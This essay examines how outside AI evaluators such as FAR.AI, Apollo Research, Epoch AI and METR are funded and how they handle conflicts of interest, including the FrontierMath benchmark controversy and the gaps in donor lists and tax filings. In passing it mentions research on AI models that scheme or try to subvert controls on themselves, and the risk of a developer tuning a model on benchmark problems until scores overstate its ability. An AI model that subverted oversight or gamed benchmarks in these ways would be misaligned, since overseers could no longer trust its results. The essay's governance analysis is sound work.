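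A 10% cap is far stricter than the 50% limit METR once placed on gifts from company staff. An organisation can survive losing a tenth of its income, so its directors can risk publishing something a client will hate. The people doing the tests may be less secure. In the $20 million example, $2 million could pay for an entire evaluation team, whose members would know their jobs depended on it. All of that money could also come from one company, because FAR.AI's cap applies to developers as a group. A second limit of perhaps 3% per company would address this, and a promise to keep the team on for a year after losing a client would also help.

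Outsiders can't yet check whether FAR.AI stays within the cap. It promises to disclose the fraction of its revenue that comes from consulting for for-profit developers, but gives no figure alongside that promise. It publishes its Form 990 returns, the latest for 2024, where the line for service fees sets an upper limit on its consulting income. For example, if fees were $1 million out of $20 million in revenue, fees from developers could be at most 5% of revenue. But the public return doesn't identify all the clients and, like METR's, can't rule out company grants. FAR.AI could settle the question with a one-sentence disclosure each year.

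FAR.AI's publication terms probably matter more than its cap. It keeps the right to publish what it learns from paid work as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restrict its rights. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a security flaw, but not to protect a company from competitive damage. It also promises to tell readers when paid consulting has informed its research.

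However, FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It refuses agreements that would restrict its comments on publicly available models. If FAR.AI found that an unreleased model helps with weapons design and the company released it anyway, FAR.AI might have to repeat the test on the public version before it could warn anyone, and safeguards on that version might hide the underlying ability. How long a client can keep a finding secret therefore doesn't depend on whether it supplies 1% or 10% of FAR.AI's revenue.

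### Apollo's conflict rules

Apollo generally asks for fair market value from the organisations it works for, so that it neither subsidises a company by charging too little nor accepts a gift by charging too much. But fair market value is hard to establish when few organisations sell the service and the prices are confidential. Apollo could make it easier to check by publishing its daily rates.

Apollo also refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. The rule is necessary, but companies have little reason to resist it, since a bonus for a good result would be close to a bribe and few would put one in writing. According to a second-hand summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to favourable results. Renewal is a harder problem. If a company hires Apollo again after a mild report and drops it after a harsh one, it has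 tied payment to results without breaking the rule. A fixed contract for several models, with payment due whatever Apollo finds, would at least postpone the renewal decision.

Apollo accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without the words "expects to evaluate", a company could make a grant in spring and order its first evaluation in autumn. The rule doesn't cover sales, so it would allow a company that Apollo tests to buy Apollo's monitoring tool, Watcher. Such a rule would also have allowed the consulting fees that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

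The rule also doesn't cover investors who own part of a tested company. Such investors could create a conflict of interest for any venture-funded evaluator, such as Vals AI. Apollo's wording would allow such a fund to invest because Apollo doesn't evaluate the fund.

Apollo also recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Neither FAR.AI's cap nor METR's ban on company money covers personal financial interests. Koivula and Tlaie note that some of the technical staff for assessments may come from AI companies, and that these people usually can't sell their shares right away. Someone who left OpenAI for Apollo with $2 million in shares would have far more at stake in a test of OpenAI's model than Apollo would have in the fee.

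Recusal removes people who know the company well, and a small evaluator may have no one to replace them. Apollo's published summary doesn't define a financial interest. A drafter should decide whether it includes a spouse's shares, an index fund or an outstanding job offer. Recusal from a "specific evaluation" may also still let a senior manager set the team's budget or approve its report, so the rule should cover those decisions as well.

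Apollo's last conflict-of-interest rule is that it won't accept work that would misrepresent its research. Outsiders can hardly check whether Apollo follows this rule, but an employee can cite it when a client asks for a more flattering summary.

Apollo's rules don't limit its income from AI companies, so it could earn all its income from one client and still comply. Its publishing norms give each new project the strictest level of privacy by default, and staff have to justify sharing more. Apollo does this because some of its research could be dangerous if misused. As a side effect, readers can't infer much when Apollo publishes nothing about a model.

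Apollo Research's recent agreement with OpenAI is more open. Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

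Conversations with OpenAI's employees are more restricted. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This is a real safeguard, although a refusal will alarm the public much less than what the employee said.

Four months is also short, and the research nonprofit Transluce has only six weeks for its pilot, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. An evaluator that hopes for a second term would be writing its first report just as the company decides whether to invite it back, a problem with any pilot, whether or not the evaluator is paid. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A cool-off period normally delays a person's move between two organisations,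 which makes it harder for a company to reward an assessor with a job.

### Epoch AI's contract terms

Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations but also works for AI companies, governments and investment firms. Before it takes on a project, it asks whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, and whether Epoch can publish the work and will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. Its prices should at least match those of industry consultants, and it puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research.

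Epoch's questions to itself are weaker than rules. FAR.AI would breach its policy if developers supplied 11% of its revenue, but Epoch could accept a project with poor publication terms because the project scored well on the other questions, and nobody could show that Epoch had broken a promise. Epoch says it works to find acceptable compromises when it can't publish. A consultancy may need that flexibility, but an evaluator whose findings affect whether a company releases a model should make editorial independence a condition of accepting a project.

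Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organization was considering testing unreleased models but worried that non-disclosure agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. At the time, its public evaluations covered models that anyone could use, so it had less reason to accept a company's conditions.

Epoch discloses more about its clients than FAR.AI's or Apollo's policy does. It lists its engagements by name and year, including work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may omit those under $30,000. It doesn't give the amounts, so a reader can see that Epoch worked for OpenAI in 2026 but not whether OpenAI supplied 1% or 20% of Epoch's income.

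Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that the gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, since Epoch would have more money if AI advanced quickly and raised the price of talent. But it also gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in good news about that progress. Any single benchmark result probably has a tiny effect on a diversified portfolio. An evaluator whose reports could delay a release should still not invest in the companies it tests, and it would lose little by doing so.

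### The seven test cases again

The seven cases used earlier to test METR's rule give quite different results here. The table is based on the published wording of each policy, and an organisation may be stricter in practice.

| Case | FAR.AI | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company pays a fee for an evaluation | Yes, within the cap | Yes, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Yes |
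| A company's charitable foundation offers a grant | Yes, within the cap if it acts for the company | Unclear | Yes, with disclosure |
| A serving employee of a frontier AI company gives | Yes, outside the cap | Yes | Yes |
| A former employee gives | Yes, outside the cap | Yes | Yes |
| A donor gives shares in a frontier AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A foundation with a holding in a frontier AI company offers a grant | Yes, outside the cap unless it acts for the company | Yes | Yes |
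| A company supplies free tokens | Yes, but the cap may not count them | Yes within a contract, otherwise unclear | Yes, probably with disclosure |

It is unclear whether Apollo's rule on grants from organisations it evaluates also covers grants from a company's foundation, since the foundation is a separate organisation. Apollo could settle this by adding "or their affiliates" to the rule.

If FAR.AI doesn't record free tokens as revenue, a developer could pay $2 million in fees and give another $2 million in tokens while the official share stayed at 10%. Counting tokens at their public price would avoid this.

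All three organisations wrote these rules mainly with client companies in mind, and the rules place few limits on individual donors. In the $20 million example, FAR.AI could comply while taking $2 million from developers and $12 million from their employees, though nothing suggests that it takes such sums. But an evaluator that adopted only the cap could depend more on the industry's wealth than one that charged fees worth 15% of its income and refused gifts from company staff. A cap on fees and METR's rule on employee gifts address different sources of money, and an evaluator could adopt both.

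### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), assessing whether models follow human intentions, and testing safeguards. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said it was paying for the work directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work".

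Urgency is a reasonable excuse for not waiting for the pooled or government funding that Anthropic prefers in the long term, which could take years to set up. It is a less convincing reason to choose a firm that already does a lot of business with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the biggest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic also announced an expanded partnership with Accenture, including a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI as an advantage for testing. It may well be one, but some of that experience comes from the same sales work that a harsh report could harm.

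On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. The conditions do not rule out fees, but they require that evaluators take no payment contingent on their findings, that frontier AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that they have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies. Accenture seems to fail the last condition. It might meet Apollo's rules, which restrict grants and investments but not ordinary trade.

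A revenue cap would also do little here. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so Anthropic's payments could be very large for this field and still be far below 10% of Accenture's revenue. Faculty, however, might depend on them heavily. For a large firm, the cap has to apply to the unit that does the evaluations, and the firm should report its other business with the client separately.

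If Accenture spends $1 billion of its own money on evaluation capacity, it will presumably have a further incentive to keep AI companies buying evaluations. The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but a reputation for harsh evaluations could deter all of them.

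Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, and METR's work with Anthropic is unpaid. This could eventually allow a useful comparison between paid and unpaid teams. If both examined the same model with similar access, a consistent difference in how harshly they reported would be worth investigating. The comparison would be rough because the teams' methods and staff will also differ.

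### The FrontierMath case

Epoch learned the importance of contract terms from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It built a pilot with money from Nat Friedman, a technology investor, then approached several possible funders for the full version. OpenAI agreed to fund it and contribute technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.

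Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model the following month. For several weeks after the announcement, readers therefore had no way of knowing who had paid for the benchmark.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Sevilla later wrote that Epoch had told only those who explicitly asked. Many of the others probably assumed that only Epoch would hold the problems. Some might have refused to take part if they had known that an AI company would receive them.

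On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch still didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

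That came out in January, after an Epoch contractor complained online. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch "should have pushed harder" for the right to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians. He said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch had a holdout set of problems reserved for independent testing.

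Epoch had not finished the holdout set when OpenAI reported o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing". The finished set was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions for these but not the solutions, and would have both for the other 250.

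A holdout of 50 problems can expose only a large distortion. If a model solves 25% of such problems on average, chance alone could easily move its holdout score by about 12 percentage points in either direction. If the model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 5% on the holdout, Epoch would have good reason to suspect that access had helped, but a holdout score of 18% would be very weak evidence of that.

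Epoch disclosed the funding late, disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access later still, and left many contributors uninformed, but it has not been established that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI had not answered a question about this when Meyer (2025) reported on the affair on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, attacked how OpenAI had presented o3 and demanded to know whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly, but he produced no evidence that it had. The jump from 2% to 25% isn't evidence either, because a model that was much better at mathematics would also score higher.

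A promise not to train on a test's problems would still allow a developer to use them in other ways. For example, it could run successive versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. The final score would then overstate the model's ability, even if the developer had kept its promise. Anyone who gives a company access to a test should therefore put in writing whether the company may use it during development, and how often.

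OpenAI's control over the problems also limited what other people could check. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, so it kept its editorial independence, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI was the only AI company with access, and Sevilla acknowledged that this had reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

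None of the funding limits above would clearly have prevented this. OpenAI's payment could have been within a 10% cap if Epoch's other income was large enough, and nothing suggests that the payment depended on o3's score. FAR.AI's promise to acknowledge paid work in its publications comes closest, but it would help only if FAR.AI refused any contract that delayed the acknowledgement. The limits lack a simple contract term allowing the evaluator to name the client, and describe what the client owns and can see, from the day the evaluator publishes anything based on the work.

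Epoch has since adopted something close to this. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. For future benchmarks, it also promised to keep ownership and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by offering any company controlled access for a fee. The ownership promise is the most valuable, because an evaluator that owns its test can let a sceptic check it without the client's permission.

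Epoch kept working with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned a set of even harder problems, and as with the original benchmark, no other AI company had access to them. Epoch's public list for 2026 includes two more projects with OpenAI: an audit of the FrontierMath data and a verifier for a related collection of open problems. The audit is awkward because OpenAI has an interest in how a benchmark it owns scores its models, but this time anyone who reads a FrontierMath result can look up the connection.

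## Reading a published donor list

Epoch publishes its clients and donors together, with dates and, for most donations, amounts. METR names many of its supporters but gives no amounts. FAR.AI posts its tax returns, which contain totals but no donor names. It named its main supporters in an announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). None of the three publishes enough to show exactly whom it depends on, but other public records fill some of the gaps.

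### What to check

An old list can omit an evaluator's largest current donor, so it helps to check first when the list was last updated. The newest donations on Epoch's list are from October 2026, so in mid-November the list was fairly current. METR gives no dates, so a reader can't tell whether the Pew Charitable Trusts donated to METR once, in 2024, or donate every year.

The reporting threshold matters too. Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more. If ten engineers at one AI company each gave $60,000, none would appear, although together they would match the largest individual donor on the list. Nothing suggests this has happened, but Epoch has no published ban on gifts from AI company staff. An evaluator can disclose such money without naming small donors by publishing the total of its smaller gifts and the amount that came from people at AI companies.

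The names on a donor list take some research to interpret. METR thanks "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm, without giving their names or number. One donor can also appear under several names. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until recently, and its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also have a foundation called Good Ventures, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders in the field. Someone comparing lists from different years could count this one source of money as three donors.

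A long donor list without amounts can make an evaluator look more independent than it is. METR names 17 people, funds and groups, and adds "many others". If all 17 had given the same amount, METR could lose any one of them and keep 94% of the money, but if one had given four fifths, losing that donor could close METR. METR received roughly $17 million through the Audacious Project, which suggests that the shares are far from equal.

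If a list dates each donation, a reader can see whether a large donor has stopped giving, or gave just before a report that affected it. But the date may be when the donor promised the money, and the payments can take years. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving granted Epoch $22.7 million, nearly as much as in the previous four years combined, so the grant probably covers more than one year.

A grant's stated purpose shows how much the donor decided about its use. Epoch lists specific purposes for about $3.4 million of Coefficient Giving's money, including $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers and $600,000 for computing. The rest seems to be general support, which Epoch can spend as it likes. General support gives a funder less say over individual projects, but an evaluator that relies on it for salaries still has to care whether the funder will renew it.

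Finally, a donor list may leave out company contracts, because a fee isn't a donation. An evaluator could earn half its income from OpenAI and still publish a complete and accurate donor list without naming OpenAI. Epoch avoids this by listing its clients as well.

| | Epoch AI | METR | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor names | Yes, above the threshold | Some | Main supporters, in its announcement |
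| Amounts | Yes, with one exception | No | Totals only |
| Dates | Month and year | No | Year only |
| Purpose | Usually | No | Only in general terms |
| Threshold | $70,000 for donations, $30,000 for contracts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Company contracts | Client, year and type of work | States that it takes no money from AI companies | Total fees, without client names |
| Latest information | October 2026 | Undated | 2024 returns, January 2026 announcement |

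### What Epoch's donations add up to

On 17 November 2026, Epoch's list included nine grants from Coefficient Giving worth $47,845,707. The other donations with stated amounts came to $2,211,000, so Coefficient Giving had given 95.6% of the $50,056,707 that Epoch itemised. The yearly figures show that this dependence has been steady.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other itemised donors | Coefficient Giving's share |
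|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 99% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86% |
| 2026, to October | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 98% |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $2,211,000 | 96% |

In 2025, Epoch seemed to be finding other donors, including several individuals who gave $100,000 or more. The October 2026 grant then outweighed all of their donations. That grant is 45% of everything on the list, but Coefficient Giving's share would still be 93% without the donations from October 2026.

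The 96% is a share of Epoch's itemised donations, not of its total income. It excludes donations below $70,000 and all income from contracts, including those with AI companies. It also excludes a December 2025 grant from Schmidt Sciences for a pilot of open mathematics problems, because Epoch lists that grant without an amount.

Coefficient Giving's share would be 87% if the missing money came to $5 million, and 80% if it came to $10 million. The missing money would have to exceed $45 million for the share to fall below half, which seems very unlikely for an organisation of Epoch's size. The conclusion that Epoch depends mainly on one funder is therefore safe, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

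The second-largest source is also less clear than it looks. Epoch lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants on behalf of wealthy donors, including Tallinn. If he was also behind the fund's two grants to Epoch, he gave about $1.25 million across the two entries, which is still only 2.5% of the total.

METR's rule does not address Epoch's dependence on Coefficient Giving, because Coefficient Giving is not an AI company. (Whether the people behind it own shares in one is a separate question.) The more immediate risk, as usual with philanthropic money, is that the funder's priorities decide what Epoch studies. Epoch could hardly replace a funder of this size quickly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates that Good Ventures money has made up 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety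 research. The estimate is rough, but if it is close, an evaluator that fell out with this funder would have to compete for a much smaller pool of money. The article also cites a post in which Coefficient Giving argued that the field needs more funders.

### What Form 990 shows

Epoch chose what to put on its list, but a US charity has less choice about what goes in its Form 990, which reports its revenue, spending, assets and leaders' pay. A further schedule covers loans, grants and business dealings with insiders, such as officers and their relatives, as ProPublica explains on its page for an unrelated charity, *Farm Arts Collective Inc*. If an evaluator rented its office from a company controlled by one of its directors, the rent might appear there.

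FAR.AI had revenue of $24.3 million and expenses of $8.6 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, an online database that summarises the filing. Contributions made up 95.7% of the revenue, so everything else, including consulting fees and interest, came to about $1 million, or 4.3%. Its consulting fees were therefore within its 10% cap for the year, although any grants from developers would be counted as contributions and not shown separately.

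A charity lists its large donors on Schedule B of its return. The list generally covers anyone who gave at least $5,000, although a charity with broad public support can limit it to donors who gave more than 2% of its contributions. Federal law stops the IRS from publishing the names for most charities, and the charity may remove them from the copies it hands out. Private foundations, however, have to reveal their donors.

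The secrecy exists mainly because people may stop supporting an unpopular cause if they fear exposure. The Supreme Court relied on a similar argument in 2021, when it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their Schedule B. The state had promised to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 schedules online. Someone who gives $5,000 to a controversial charity has a good claim to privacy, but the claim is weaker for someone who provides a third of an evaluator's budget, since the public is supposed to rely on the evaluator's findings. The law allows an evaluator to publish its donors' names with their permission.

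Even without names, a donor list can show whether a charity depends on a few large donors. The copy of Schedule B that a charity provides should normally keep the amounts, unless an amount would identify the donor. If an evaluator with $20 million in contributions lists one anonymous gift of $12 million, it clearly depends on that donor. Many charities also have to calculate how much of their support over five years came from large private donors. They add up the part of each donor's total that exceeds 2% of all support. For a charity with $50 million in support, the 2% is $1 million, so a donor who gave $11 million adds $10 million to this figure.

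Form 990s can become public long after the gifts they cover, however. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file by 15 May, and can easily get an extension to 15 November. A gift from January 2025 may stay out of the public record until November 2026, or later if the IRS is slow to release the return. In late August 2026, the newest return on FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* page was for 2024, and the only METR return on ProPublica was also for 2024. METR raised its $71 million in commitments in 2026, so they should first affect the return due in 2027, which won't publicly name the donors.

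An evaluator's early donations can be even harder to trace. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 as a project of the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that handles money for other projects. Donations from that period would be on the fund's return, mixed with those for its other projects. Donations to METR from its time inside the Alignment Research Center are hard to trace for the same reason.

### How a fund hides the giver

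A donor-advised fund can hide the original donor even when a tax return names the source of a grant. The donor gets the tax deduction when paying into the fund, but the sponsoring charity then legally owns the money. Records of later grants therefore list the sponsor, and the donor can ask to stay anonymous even to the recipient.

The largest entry in FAR.AI's records probably came through a donor-advised fund. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants from other organisations' Form 990 filings, lists four grants to FAR.AI in 2025, worth about $15.4 million. The National Philanthropic Trust, one of the largest sponsors of donor-advised funds in the US, gave $14,420,253, or 94% of the total. The public can't tell who recommended this funding. It could have been one of the supporters FAR.AI named in its announcement, several unrelated people, or someone FAR.AI has never mentioned. FAR.AI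 may know, and could publish the answer if the donor agreed.

Epoch already names the people who give to it through donor-advised funds. It labels three gifts this way, from Tallinn, Likith Govindaiah and Carl Shulman, which came to $1.1 million. If a donor insists on anonymity, an evaluator can still publish the amount and confirm that it knows who the donor is and that the person doesn't work for an AI company. Readers would have to take the evaluator's word about the donor, but they would know how much of its money came from anonymous donors.

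Donor-advised funds also distort the five-year figure for large private donors, because that figure leaves out gifts from publicly supported charities and the IRS generally treats a fund's sponsor as one. A single billionaire could finance most of an evaluator through a sponsor, and the evaluator would appear on its tax return to have broad public support.

A grant from a pooled fund may have no single original donor. One of FAR.AI's principal supporters is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum backs. The Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FAR.AI disclosed the connection but not the amount. Readers can't tell how much of the grant came from AI companies, or which companies contributed.

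Other evaluators may have received money in the same way. Longterm Wiki reproduces what appears to be the AI Safety Fund's list of projects, which includes work by SecureBio and work by Apollo Research on detecting scheming in AI agents. Apollo has a rule against grants from companies it evaluates, but it is unclear whether the rule covers those companies' foundations or funds they help finance. An evaluator that takes a grant from such a fund should disclose the amount and who finances the fund. It could also ask the fund what share of its money comes from AI companies and publish the answer.

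METR's donor list credits pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, without naming anyone who paid into them. Longview also advises major philanthropists, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview moves most of its money through recommendations to them. If a philanthropist followed Longview's advice and gave to METR directly, the money would not pass through the pooled fund. METR could list that donor by name or among the "many others", so the mention of Longview's funds gives little idea of how much money Longview influences.

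### Checking the list against the givers' records

Funders sometimes publish details that recipients leave out. METR mentions recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund but not the amount or the donor. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* names Jaan Tallinn as the donor for 2025 and gives the amount as $120,000 plus $428,000 in matching pledges. The $548,000 is about 4% of what METR received in contributions in 2024, so METR could probably manage without it. But Tallinn's name doesn't appear anywhere on METR's list, so a reader of the list would have had no reason to look up his investments.

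Donors' records can also reveal gifts below an evaluator's disclosure threshold. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, published a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, which is developing a common format for evaluation results. If Epoch had received the same amount, it could have left the grant off its list, but the grant would still have appeared on the donor's website.

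US charities and foundations report their grants on their own tax returns, which is how Grantable can list payments to FAR.AI. Individuals, government agencies and most foreign foundations don't file such returns. This may partly explain why the grants in Grantable's data for 2025 come to only about half of the $30 million FAR.AI announced. The announcement also counted commitments, some of which may be paid in later years.

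Adding up funders' records can count money twice if it passes through two organisations. Manifund, a platform that passes on money from other donors, warns in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* that some of the totals overlap, for example when a fund makes its grants through Manifund. The bulletin also describes many of its figures as best guesses. Epoch lists a $200,000 donation from Leopold Aschenbrenner "awarded via Manifund". Someone who found this payment in both Aschenbrenner's and Manifund's records could count it as $400,000.

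A search like this takes perhaps an afternoon per evaluator. A reader with less time could check only the largest donors, since a hidden conflict matters most when the evaluator could not afford to lose the donor's money.

### When the evaluator owns AI shares

A donor list doesn't cover money that an evaluator earns on its own investments. Epoch discloses that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks, but not how much it has invested or in which companies.

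Epoch's reasoning is that AI stocks would pay off when its work matters most. Suppose an evaluator has $20 million in reserves and puts $5 million into AI stocks. If AI advances quickly and the stocks double, it gains $5 million just when researchers cost more and governments urgently need its work. If progress stalls and the stocks halve, it loses $2.5 million when its work is probably less urgent. Ordinary bonds would be safer, but they wouldn't provide that extra money when AI advances quickly.

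Some of Epoch's readers manage money for a living, which strengthens the objection that its stocks give it an interest in good news about AI. Its clients have included Sequoia Capital Global Equities and an AI unit of the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch also runs the data center tracker that Coefficient Giving paid for. If the tracker showed construction slowing, investors might sell chip stocks, including ones Epoch also owns. Outsiders can't tell how much Epoch would lose without knowing the size of its holding.

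Whoever manages Epoch's portfolio could also trade on its results, which staff know before anyone else does. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. An evaluator could prevent it by giving an outside manager control of the investments and banning trades around major publications.

An evaluator could avoid owning shares in the companies it tests by buying a broad technology fund that excludes them, and publish each year what percentage of its reserves is in the fund. Epoch would have to avoid Alphabet, because Epoch has evaluated models for Google DeepMind. Shares in chip makers might still rise in a boom, but owning them would create some conflict with Epoch's research on computing.

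Epoch deserves credit for disclosing the holding. Other evaluators may own some of the same companies through index funds without mentioning it. Form 990 includes the total value of a charity's publicly traded investments, so a reader can see whether a US evaluator has any, but the charity doesn't have to name the stocks.

### Who funds the field as a whole

One evaluator's donor list doesn't show whether its competitors depend on the same donors. If Coefficient Giving funded one evaluator, a reader could compare its findings with those of ten others that had different funders. But if it funded most of them, agreement between them would be less reassuring, because they might all have chosen questions that Coefficient Giving considers important.

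*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, attempts to map these connections. It found 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, of which only about 166, or about two per card, were not internal.

These numbers count evaluations without measuring the effort behind them. A company's automated test might take an hour and an outside team's study several weeks, yet each could count as one evaluation. Companies also choose what to cite in their system cards, so an outside test they left out would be missing from the map. An evaluator's work on a model after its release would be missing too.

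Like the system cards, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on how outsiders could audit AI companies, indicates that there are few outside evaluators. It describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. The report relied on its authors' experience where published sources were lacking, so this is partly expert opinion.

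Some clustering of funding would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, but the mapping study found more concentration than chance would explain. This is not a very demanding test, because nobody would expect funders to choose at random. A few have far more money than the rest, and funders naturally support evaluators who share their concerns. To judge the danger of this concentration, one would need to know how many evaluators would have to close if a particular funder stopped paying.

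Donor lists like METR's don't include amounts, so they can't show how concentrated an evaluator's funding is. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* acknowledges that its network includes only what evaluators and funders disclose. The missing information could bias the results in either direction. If evaluators leave out hundreds of small donors, their funding looks more concentrated than it is. If one person gives under their own name, through a donor-advised fund and through a pooled fund, one source may look like three, which makes the funding look less concentrated. The second error is more serious when checking independence, because it can make a dependent evaluator look independent.

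The study calls for more transparency and a wider base of funders. Evaluators could improve transparency with fairly little effort by publishing the date, amount and original source of every large payment, with fees and donations in the same table. Companies could state in their system cards who paid for each outside evaluation.

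## What funders disclose about their own stakes in AI companies

A donor list can give every name, date and amount without showing what the donors own. Funders can disclose this in a conflict note, a statement on a grant's web page about their ties to the recipient or to a company that the recipient's work affects. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote at least one unusually frank note before it generally stopped publishing them. Its record helps show what a note can disclose and why a funder might not want to publish one.

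### What a conflict note can state

A funder's conflict-of-interest note can cover personal ties, board seats, holdings and recusals. A grant officer might be reluctant to disappoint a spouse or housemate. A funder's representative who sits on an organisation's board has a duty to that organisation. A funder with a holding in a company gains or loses money with it. If the note covers recusals, readers can tell whether anyone dealt with the conflict or only disclosed it.

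When a foundation funds an evaluator, its most important tie is often to a company the evaluator tests. For example, a foundation might have no connection with METR's staff but own shares in Anthropic, whose models METR tests. A disclosure that covers only ties between the funder and the grantee would omit those shares.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the page for a grant of $30 million over three years, includes an early example of a conflict-of-interest disclosure. Under the grant, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also mentioned the board seat on its website. Near the end of its page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were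 its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

According to the page's two-sentence note, at least two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it picked OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership. The note gives readers reason to ask whether these two advisers swayed the decision. They may not have, since Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

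Open Philanthropy didn't say on the page whether Karnofsky took part in recommending the grant. It also didn't mention any stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit without shareholders.

These personal ties have since become financial. The Amodeis co-founded Anthropic, Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, and he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The newsletter found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. Before Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares, including her husband's options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They would be worth about $16.9 billion at $70 a share, the bottom of the offer range. The 2017 note does not show this stake, so a funder that publishes conflict notes has to date them and update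 them for as long as the grant runs.

### Open Philanthropy's move to internal disclosure

In August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI page, Open Philanthropy generally stopped disclosing relationships in its grant write-ups and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. It did this because some of the disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of its staff and grantees. It still allowed grants to people its staff knew, because ruling them out would have meant missing some of its best opportunities, but it required staff to disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant.

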